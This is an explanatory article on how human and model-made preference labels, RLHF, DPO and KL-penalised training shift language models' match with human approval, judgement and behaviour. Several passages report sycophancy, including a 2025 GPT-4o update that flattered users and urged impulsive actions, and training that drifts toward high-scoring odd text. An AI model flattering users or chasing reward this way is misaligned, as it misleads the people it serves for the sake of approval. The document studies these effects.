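# How human feedback data changes the match between AI models and human thinking

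## What it means for a model to match human thinking

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes by picking one token after another. The chatbots that most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out this way, and developers then train them further using judgements about which answers are better, usually called human feedback. Researchers who have tested the common claim that this feedback brings a model closer to human thinking, or to human values, have measured quite different things, and a model can move closer to people on one measure while moving away on another.

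### From a base model to an assistant

Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model so that it gives a high probability to whatever token actually came next. Since people wrote most of the text, predicting it well means learning how people explain, joke, argue and make mistakes. Nothing in this objective favours true sentences over common ones. Training the model only to predict text also makes it clumsy to use, because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question, as on an exam sheet.

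Post-training is the whole process of turning a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. This calculation is almost the same as in pretraining, but the texts are new. After SFT, the model answers questions instead of continuing them.

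Preference training uses preference data, in which each example has a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the labels to train a reward model that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the label only records which answer is better, so both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

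Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the label with a test. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this stage in detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A maths answer earns 1 if an algebra program finds it equal to the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Code is rewarded for passing test cases, and where a prompt sets constraints on the answer, short functions check whether the answer meets all of them. These rewards don't depend on anyone's taste, but the same stage also includes open-ended chat, which has no such test, so another language model reads the answer and gives it a mark between 0 and 1.

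The relative importance of the training stages has changed over the years. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, start with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, which used SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes had settled on SFT, then DPO, then training on checkable answers. In 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of training its R1 model. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists, in maths or code for example, and then train one general model to reproduce their outputs. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning, the developers prepared about 2.15 million prompts for SFT, 260,000 for DPO and 172,000 for reinforcement learning. A study that compares a base model with the finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all the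 stages, not the effect of preference labels alone.

### Where the labels come from

When the term "human feedback" was coined, people supplied all the labels, and they still supply many. Developers hire annotators, often through specialist vendors, agree on long written instructions with them and receive the labels in weekly batches. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. Users also supply labels. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which is better, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about a failed update, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals the company trains on. On Arena, a public website, volunteers vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do so mostly in English. Depending on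 the product, such votes are used for training or only to rank models.

Models can also do the labelling. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale example. In it, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers can also give a model judge the guidelines they wrote for human labellers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did this and added up to eight labelled examples. Model labels are attractive because they are cheaper. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's label less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used figures of $1.30 for a human-labelled example and about one cent for a synthetic one, including the cost of writing the conversation.

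The companies with the strongest models do not publish their data mix, so it is hard to say exactly how common model-made labels are. Open recipes give firmer numbers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3's everyday assistant. GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 125,000 of them. For another 125,000, the developers assumed that a large model (Qwen3 32B) gives a better answer than a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B), and no one compared the two answers. The last 10,000 are synthetic multi-turn conversations. RLHFlow, a collection of older open datasets, has 796,000 pairs. Going by the source list in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), GPT-4 annotated about 45% of them, and about a third trace back to human annotators or Reddit users.

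Labels made by models are now common in open work. Leading labs may differ, since Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Frequent agreement with people doesn't show that a model's labels can replace theirs, because the two can still differ systematically on the remaining comparisons, and training picks up systematic differences. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge model on 50 helpfulness comparisons. Its pick matched one person's 72% of the time and another's 76%, while the two people matched each other 80% of the time. Both people had co-written the study, and with 50 comparisons each figure has a margin of error of roughly twelve points. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared human and model judges on long answers with references and found substantially different patterns of preference, including in some cases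 a bias among the model judges towards surface features such as length. Both results fit Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels are consistent but more biased.

### Four kinds of match

The simplest kind of match is approval, meaning that people like the answer. For example, someone reads two drafts of a wedding toast and picks the warmer one. The standard measure is win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Banerjee and colleagues compute it over 2,048 test prompts per task and shuffle the order of the answers, since judges can favour a position. Their judge is a model, as is often the case now, so this kind of win rate is only an estimate of human approval.

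Matching people's considered judgement is harder than matching their first reactions. Suppose a founder shows a chatbot a business plan and clicks thumbs-up on the reply that calls it brilliant. A week later, after an hour with an accountant, the founder might prefer the reply that pointed out a cash-flow problem. To measure this kind of match, researchers count how often the model agrees with a reference judgement from people with time and relevant knowledge, such as an expert panel's verdict or an answer key. Some agreement happens by chance, so they often report Cohen's κ, which is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. The 80% agreement between the two people in *Human or Synthetic?* gives a κ of 0.58. On summaries, where the same two people agreed 60% of the time, κ is 0.21, not far above the 0 expected from chance alone.

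That low figure points to a weakness in the idea of a reference judgement, because on many questions people do not agree on one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotation responses are not preferences at all, because people answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A label can therefore record what an annotator approved of at one moment but be weak evidence of what they would stand by.

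In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users had rated the update well in trials, although some testers had found it slightly "off". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

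Behavioural match means that a model's probabilities predict what people actually do, including their mistakes, rather than what they endorse. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, a participant sees strings of letters and presses one key for English words and another for non-words. The participant presses the non-word key for "seaplane". A good model of people has to give some probability to that mistake.

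Binz and colleagues use log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each response a person made. They report it with the sign reversed, so lower is better. If one person in ten gets "seaplane" wrong, a model that gives the error a probability of 10% scores 0.33. A model that gives it 0.1% scores 0.69, about twice as bad, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability.

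Other researchers use correlation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, took 10,050 decisions from bargaining, persuasion and similar games, and recorded the probability a model gave to a choice such as accepting an offer. They correlated those probabilities with what the players did, coding acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. Correlation is less strict than log-likelihood, because if a model's probabilities are all twenty points too high, its log-likelihood changes but its correlation with human choices does not.

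The title of that paper refers to an old distinction in the social sciences between normative accounts, which concern what people should do or would endorse, and descriptive accounts, which concern what they do. Approval and considered judgement are normative, and behavioural match is descriptive. The two coincide when people act as they think they should, but differ when people bluff, bear grudges or misread a word like "seaplane". Shapira and colleagues argue that training a model on signals of human preference has a different objective from modelling human behaviour, even though both use data from people.

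Representational match concerns whether a model groups concepts the way people do. People may differ, for example, on whether "cat" is closer to "rat", another animal, or to "meow", the sound a cat makes. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers measure how similar two embeddings are, typically by the cosine of the angle between them. They can compare these measurements with human similarity ratings, or check whether the embeddings give the same answer as people when the task is to find the odd one out of three concepts. Studdiford (2025) ran a three-concept task of this sort on more than 75 models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*.

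The measured match also depends on which human data is used. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses one set of ratings for similarity and another for relatedness. "Cat" and "meow" would be rated as related but not very similar. The match can differ between a model's answers and its embeddings. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), even small models often chose the word that most people chose, but the distances between their embeddings poorly reflected where people disagreed.

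### Better liked, worse at prediction

The Olmo 3 family shows how far two of these measures can diverge. On one of them, approval, preference training clearly succeeded. *Olmo 3* reports win rates on AlpacaEval, a test that uses a judge model to compare answers with a fixed set of reference answers and corrects for length. The 32-billion-parameter assistant's win rate rose from 42.2% after SFT to 69.7% after preference training, and the 7-billion-parameter version's rose from 21.8% to 43.3%.

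Binz and colleagues tested models from the same family on their psychology transcripts and found that the post-trained versions predicted human responses less well than their base models. The loss was modest, averaging 0.11 standard deviations across the instruction-tuned models of all three families in the study. The win rates isolate the step from SFT to DPO, whereas Binz and colleagues compared the base model with the finished one, so SFT or the later reinforcement learning could account for some or all of the loss. Even so, the two results together mean that a rising win rate can't be read as evidence that a model has become more like people in general.

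Preference data trains a model directly for approval, because the labels record approval (or estimate it, when a model is the judge). The training objective does not include considered judgement, the prediction of behaviour or the grouping of concepts. Those may improve along with approval, stay the same or get worse, and only experiments can show which. Results so far conflict. Work from 2024 found feedback-trained models more human-like on language tasks, while the large comparisons of 2026 found post-trained models worse at predicting what people do.

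## How people's choices between answers change a model

Preference training starts with someone reading two answers to the same prompt and picking one. Suppose the prompt is "Is it rude to leave a party without saying goodbye?" Answer A says that slipping out of a big party is fine and suggests thanking the host the next day. Answer B says that a guest should always find the host first. Both are reasonable, and 75% of annotators pick A. After training, the model might give answer A 67% of the time, 98% of the time, or practically always. The result depends on how often the model gave A before training and how strongly training favors the answers people pick.

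### From votes to a score

Annotators often rate how much better one answer is than the other. A common scale has five steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight steps, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers still reduce such ratings to a record of which answer won. Annotators can also rank several answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

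A 75:25 split is realistic. With that split, two randomly chosen annotators would agree about the party question 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports 37% disagreement, or about 63% agreement, in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic. The InstructGPT labellers agreed more often, 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a split of about 84:16 if every pair of answers divided them in the same proportion.

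To turn votes into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. The gap in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds. If people choose A 75% of the time, they choose it three times for every time they choose B, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% majority has odds of nine to one, which doubles the gap to about 2.20. Adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps.

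The model assumes that answers can be placed on a single scale of preference. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, then A must beat C 90% of the time. Real choices can break this rule or even form a cycle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, and no set of rewards can then reproduce them. A single scale also averages the preferences of annotator groups that disagree.

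The labels record only which answer won, so the gap measures how many people prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. A slight preference that nearly everyone shares produces a larger gap than a strong preference that three-quarters of people hold. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to account for strength of preference by requiring a wider gap between answers that annotators had rated further apart. Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

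The reward model that produces these scores is itself a language model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

People choose A in three out of four comparisons on the party question, so the average loss at a gap of d is −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d). The loss is 0.69 with no gap and falls to its minimum of 0.56 at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the gap the reward model learns. At a gap of 3, the loss rises to 0.80, because the predicted chance of a vote for B is then only 5%, and every such vote adds a large loss.

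This calculation needs many votes on the same pair. With a single vote for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no gap minimizes it. A sensible gap then has to come from votes on other prompts. The same network scores thousands of similar pairs, and people voted the other way on some of them. These votes keep the gap in check unless training runs so long that the network fits each vote separately. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, stopped training their reward models early to limit this kind of overfitting.

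### Raising the score while staying close to the start

Developers could train the language model only to earn the highest possible average reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, A has a slightly higher reward, so the best strategy is to give A every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that training a language model purely for reward unavoidably leads to this kind of collapse. A reward model is also only reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on, so unrestrained training can drift towards odd text that happens to score well.

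The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π is the model in training, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of its answers. π_base is the fixed starting model, which is usually the SFT model despite the subscript. The optimisation strength β sets how much reward counts relative to distance from π_base, so a large β lets the model move further from π_base to gain reward.

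KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_base(y)).

For each answer, the logarithm measures how much more likely training has made it. The sum averages this over the answers the trained model gives. If the probability of A rises from 50% to 75%, the divergence is 0.13. If the model always gives A, the divergence is 0.69. Always giving an answer that the starting model produced once in a million times raises it to 13.8. So the penalty is small when a model stops giving an answer it used to give, and large when it starts giving one it hardly ever gave.

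With two answers, ordinary calculus solves the problem. Let q be the starting model's probability of giving A, and p the trained model's. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to p to zero gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + β · (r(A) − r(B)).

Training thus multiplies the odds of A by e raised to the power of β times the gap. For the party question the gap is ln 3, so the odds are multiplied by 3^β. With any number of answers, the solution is

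π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(βr(y)),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant, usually written Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Many papers, including Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put β in front of the penalty instead. Their exponent is r/β, and for them a small β means a strong push.

### From a 75% majority to near-certainty

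The table shows the party question worked out for two starting models, one that answers A half the time and one that answers A 40% of the time. The last column shows how well the second model predicts the annotators' own choices, measured by negative log-likelihood, the measure Binz and colleagues used. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.56.

| Optimisation strength β | Share of A, from 50% | Share of A, from 40% | Prediction error, from 40% |
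|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 40% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 90% | 86% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 99.998% | 99.997% | 2.65 |

If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the human split exactly, and higher values exaggerate it. At β = 4, a three-to-one majority for answer A becomes a near-certainty. A model that initially gave A 40% of the time would then give B about once in 55 answers.

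The average reward keeps rising down the table, while the prediction error falls at first and then rises sharply. By β = 4, the model predicts annotators' choices less well than it did before training, when it favoured the less popular answer. Preference training can therefore bring a model closer to people's choices and then overshoot them, even when the labels have no errors. The example is invented, and it covers only annotators' choices between two answers, not their behaviour at parties. But it shows a simple way that training could raise approval while making a model match people's behaviour less closely.

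Developers usually set β well above 1. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1 in the reversed notation, which is 10 to 100 in the notation used here. They give the example of a population that splits 80 to 20. At β = 10, the fully trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues stress that even β = 1 reproduces the human split only if the model starts out evenly balanced between the two answers. If the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 against answer A, tripling A's odds still leaves them at about 333 to 1 against. Language models are hardly ever evenly balanced. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from Meta's Llama-2-7B, the model's probability of giving one rather than the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason. An answer's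 probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer is far less likely than a short one, regardless of which one people prefer.

To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues took the starting model out of the penalty and rewarded variety directly, but the small model OPT-1.3B then produced mostly meaningless text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is token by token, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. The starting model evidently keeps the text grammatical and meaningful, which the reward model alone does not. A compromise that rewards variety only among answers with a reasonably high probability under the starting model reduced the mismatch (KL divergence) between the trained Llama model and its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57.

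Whether exaggerating a majority is bad depends on why people disagree. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be able to identify a misconception that half of people hold, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. If annotators disagree because some of them misread or got tired, exaggerating the majority works like a majority vote and removes errors. Slocum and colleagues think much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF may be such noise. But in an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain asking whether its customers want a vegan dish or a spicy meat one needs the real proportions. So does a researcher who uses a model to stand in for survey respondents. The party question is closer to these cases, since the people who prefer B haven't made a mistake.

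### Two other ways to use the same votes

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without changing the language model. The program draws N answers from the starting model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. For the party question, it returns B only if all N draws are B. The starting model answers A 40% of the time, so the share of A after selection is 1 − 0.6^N, which is 64% for two draws, 87% for four and 98% for eight. These figures happen to be close to those for β = 1, 2 and 4.

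The resemblance depends on the size of the majority, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards and so treats a slim majority the same as a large one. If just 51% of annotators preferred A, training at β = 4 would raise A from 40% to about 44%. Best-of-8 would still return A 98% of the time, provided the reward model ranked the two answers correctly.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how far this selection moves the answers from the starting model. They showed that log N − (N − 1)/N, which researchers had commonly used as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper limit. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while that expression keeps growing as N increases. They also proved that answers picked from N draws beat a fresh answer from the starting model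 at most N/(N + 1) of the time, so sixteen draws can't win more than about 94% of comparisons. Drawing many answers for every question takes a lot of computation, so developers sometimes train the model on the selected answers instead, as Meta did for Llama 2.

DPO does change the model, but skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues got there by reading the solution of the standard objective backwards. Taking logarithms of π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z and rearranging gives

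r(y) = (1/β) · log(π(y) / π_base(y)) + (1/β) · log Z.

Any trained model can therefore serve as a reward model. The reward it implies for an answer is, up to a constant, how much more likely training has made that answer. The difficulty is Z, which sums over every possible answer. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Fortunately, Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the implied rewards into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

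−log σ( (1/β) · [log(π(chosen) / π_base(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_base(rejected))] ).

The numbers from the party question fit this result. At β = 1, training took A from 40% to 66.7% and B from 60% to 33.3%. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old percentages are 0.51 and −0.59, which differ by 1.10, or ln 3 again.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards, it can also fall when both probabilities drop, as long as the rejected answer's drops further. If each pair has a single label, the loss has no lowest point, as with the reward model, so how far the model moves depends largely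 on when training stops.

Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning with a reward model. Later studies that Xiao and colleagues cite found DPO less effective. This may be partly because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring new ones as the model changes.

### Where the formula stops describing real training

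Because the solution multiplies the starting probabilities, preference training reweights answers that the model can already give. An answer with probability zero would stay at zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the ideal solution keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could produce, and presents this as protection against collapse. This protection is weak in practice. At β = 10, the party model gives answer B only about once in 39,000 tries, down from 40% at the start. The same reweighting makes any trait that tends to go with high reward more common, which researchers have used to explain how sycophancy grows.

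A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so "answers it can already give" is a matter of degree. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million overtakes the rest only if β times its lead in reward exceeds 13.8. This is possible in theory at the strengths developers use, but reinforcement learning only learns from answers the model produces during training, and it may never produce that one.

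The formula also assumes that the rewards are right, and strong training magnifies sampling error just as it magnifies a majority. Suppose only 20 annotators saw the party question and 15 picked A. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. With an even start and β = 4, the trained model would give A 62% of the time at the low end of that range and 99.97% of the time at the high end.

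Training doesn't reach the ideal solution either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the formula as an ideal that reinforcement learning approximates when training runs nearly to completion and the model is flexible enough. A real network can't set its probabilities separately for every prompt, because changing its weights for one prompt affects others. Developers also stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues note reduces the bias towards the majority but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model towards the same solution. Training objectives used in practice often contain extra terms too. For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning to reverse drops in performance on standard language tests.

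Repeated rounds of training have the opposite effect. Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest model's answers, fit a new reward model and train again. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. If each round uses the previous result as its starting model and the rewards stay the same, the strengths add up. Four rounds at β = 1 each triple the odds of A, which has the same combined effect as one round at β = 4. The penalty in each round is small, but a model that began by giving answer A 40% of the time ends up giving it 98% of the time. By then annotators would rarely see answer B in a new batch, so they would have few chances to vote for it. Developers can avoid this build-up by measuring distance from the original model in every round.

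### Why even perfect training narrows a model's answers

Users and researchers have often noticed that post-trained models repeat themselves. When Slocum and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it frequently named the doctor Amelia. Recent theory suggests that such repetition would often occur even if the training were flawless.

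In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked what a model would look like if reinforcement learning perfectly solved the standard objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty. Mode collapse means that a model settles on one kind of answer when several would do. The objective has a definite ideal solution, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the objective is exactly equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the model in training to that solution. Training therefore copies a target distribution, so if the target is narrow, better training produces a narrower model.

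GX-Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers at a time to see how narrow the target is. They used the log-odds equation derived above, which holds for any pair, however many other answers there are. If two answers are equally likely under the starting model, a reward lead of only 0.1 makes one about 10^43 times as likely as the other at a commonly used penalty of 0.001 (β = 1,000 here). A gap of 0.1 between rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale corresponds to a majority of only 52.5%.

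Equal rewards lead to a different problem. When training gives every correct maths answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, the correct answers keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, whatever the value of β. If the starting model used one valid method fifteen times as often as another, the model that maximises the training objective does too.

When two answers differ in both familiarity and reward, β determines which is more likely in the target. In one of their simulations, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75, and an answer about seven times rarer had a reward of 1. The two are equally likely only at β ≈ 7.6. Below that value, the familiar answer is more likely, while at β = 100 the rarer one is about ten billion times as likely as the familiar one. The target keeps both answers common only within a limited range of β.

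A flexible model can copy a target with several peaks, whichever direction of KL divergence it minimises. Whether the target has several peaks matters more than the direction, and that depends on the rewards, the starting probabilities and β. These results correct the standard explanation, given in Lambert's textbook, that SFT spreads probability over everything in its examples while the direction of KL in reinforcement learning makes a model settle on one good region. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target.

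They also tested the idea on a real language model with a tiny task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. This collapse goes further than the theory predicts. With equal rewards, the exact solution keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process must have caused some of the collapse.

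One possible explanation, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the reward term pushes a model towards few outcomes, even when several are about equally good. The KL penalty only resists that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. Slocum and colleagues instead blame the penalty, but the two explanations disagree less than they seem to. Removing the penalty altogether would make collapse worse, as the 51% example shows. Slocum and colleagues object that a single setting controls both how closely the model keeps to the starting model's standard of good text and how varied its answers are, so developers who loosen the penalty to gain reward also lose variety.

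They propose giving the two jobs separate weights. If the weight on variety is 1 and the model starts with no preference between answers, training makes it reproduce the split in people's choices. In their doctor stories, a milder setting produced more varied names and relatives. Raising the temperature (making unlikely tokens more likely when the model writes) also added variety, but it produced non-words and scraps of computer code too. Their method worked best between the ordinary objective and full proportionality. Quality dropped near full proportionality, perhaps because the model was also reproducing the annotators' errors.

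GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method raises the reward of every good but unlikely answer by just enough to cancel the starting model's bias against it. In the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The effect was less dramatic in open-ended chat, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave to each prompt. Two ordinary methods lowered the average from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error, while the two versions of the new method raised it to 4.14 and 4.62. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193 under the ordinary methods and by about as much under the new one, while variety in wording rose in every case. At least in this experiment, ordinary training narrowed the answers much less than the perfect solution might suggest.

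A model's answers can also become more varied without matching people better. GX-Chen and colleagues construct a target that makes all sufficiently good answers equally likely. If both answers to the party question counted as good enough, a model that reached this target would give each answer half the time, although three-quarters of the annotators preferred A.

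## Why judging answers teaches a model what examples do not

A label that records only which of two answers is better contains much less information than a whole written answer, but people usually like a model's answers more after preference training than after SFT alone. Researchers have proposed four explanations. People may find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Because people judge the model's own answers, their judgements can correct mistakes that human-written examples never contain. A model may need less data to learn to judge than to learn to write. The base model may already be able to give good answers, with feedback only selecting them. More than one explanation can be true, and the experiments that made the method famous were not designed to separate them.

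### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) begins with two weaknesses of training by imitation. A model that learns by predicting example answers gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a different synonym. It also learns to reproduce the bad examples along with the good ones.

The OpenAI team used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. They trained models to imitate those summaries, paid annotators to compare pairs of summaries, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. Then they used reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty, to raise the summarization models' reward. They eventually released 64,832 of the comparisons.

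In the final test, annotators compared each model's summary with the one the poster had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a feedback-trained model of 1.3 billion parameters, and 43% of the time for a model ten times that size trained only by imitation. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation. When length was controlled for, annotators still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

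### InstructGPT and its forty annotators

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 training prompts for the SFT stage and ranked model answers to another 33,000. In a screening test, candidates generally had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better, and score about 6 out of 7 for their own answers to sensitive prompts. Most of those hired were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey were under 35. About 96% of the data was in English, and usually only one person labelled each comparison.

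In the best-known result, annotators preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples, but annotators still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers beat prompting, and reinforcement learning from human judgements beat SFT, so examples produced part of the improvement and judgements added more.

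The researchers also checked whether the model had learned only the tastes of those 40 people. They hired a second group from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test or using them to produce training data. The new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, somewhat more often than the training annotators. In another test, the researchers divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on.

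The learned preferences therefore carried over to new annotators, but these annotators did the same paid job for the same company. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had long admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say the result matches the preferences of this group rather than human values in general.

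### Recognising a good answer without being able to write it

People who can't write a good limerick can usually tell which of two is funnier. If the same is true of most answers, comparisons let annotators teach a model to write better than they do. The 61% win rate over human summaries isn't direct evidence for this, because Reddit users, not the annotators, wrote those summaries, perhaps in a hurry.

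Example answers collected from the web can be poor. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues used a standard dataset that treats the "highlights" from news sites as example summaries. Annotators preferred the first three sentences of the article to the highlights. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong. In 13 the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitates such highlights learns to make things up. Judgements would help here even if the annotators could have written excellent summaries themselves.

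A fair test would give annotators the same number of hours to write examples as to compare answers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say they were unable to run such a test because the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. InstructGPT comes closer, because the same contractors wrote answers and ranked them. But the rankings were added to the written answers and covered more prompts, so the extra improvement could partly be due to extra data.

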